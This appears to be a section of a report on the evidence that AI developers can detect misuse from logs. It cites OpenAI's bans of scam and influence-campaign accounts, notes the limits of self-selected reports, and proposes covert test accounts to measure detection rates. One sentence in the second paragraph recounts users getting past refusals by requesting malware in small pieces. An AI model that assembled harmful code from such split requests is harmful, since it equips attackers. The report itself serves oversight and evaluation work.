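### What published misuse reports can show

The best public evidence that developers can detect real misuse from logs comes from their own reports. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Some users had posed as law firms or American officials. One account's activity revealed the strategy behind a large covert influence campaign, which a count of requests could not have shown.

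MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* recounts an earlier report of Russian-speaking users who asked for malware in small pieces after the model refused their direct requests. This is good evidence for examining requests together. In August 2026 an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts led OpenAI to a fake think tank promoted by accounts in Russia. The campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

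These cases show that monitoring sometimes works, but not how often. OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and it can describe only the misuse it found. A report with 10 cases could come from a company that caught 10 of 11 attackers or 10 of 10,000. McKesson's few reports from Colorado were just as hard to interpret.

The reports also cannot show how much harm a ban prevented, because a banned user may continue with another company's model. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to reporting particular statistics, such as error rates or the number of bans.

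An outside evaluator could estimate what the logs miss by creating 100 test accounts that imitate known attackers, without telling the monitoring staff, and counting how many the staff catch. This would be better than reading a random sample of conversations, which would be intrusive and also inefficient, because in the example above a sample of 10,000 accounts would contain only one misused account on average. The test would not measure unfamiliar kinds of misuse, but it would produce a detection rate independent of the company.
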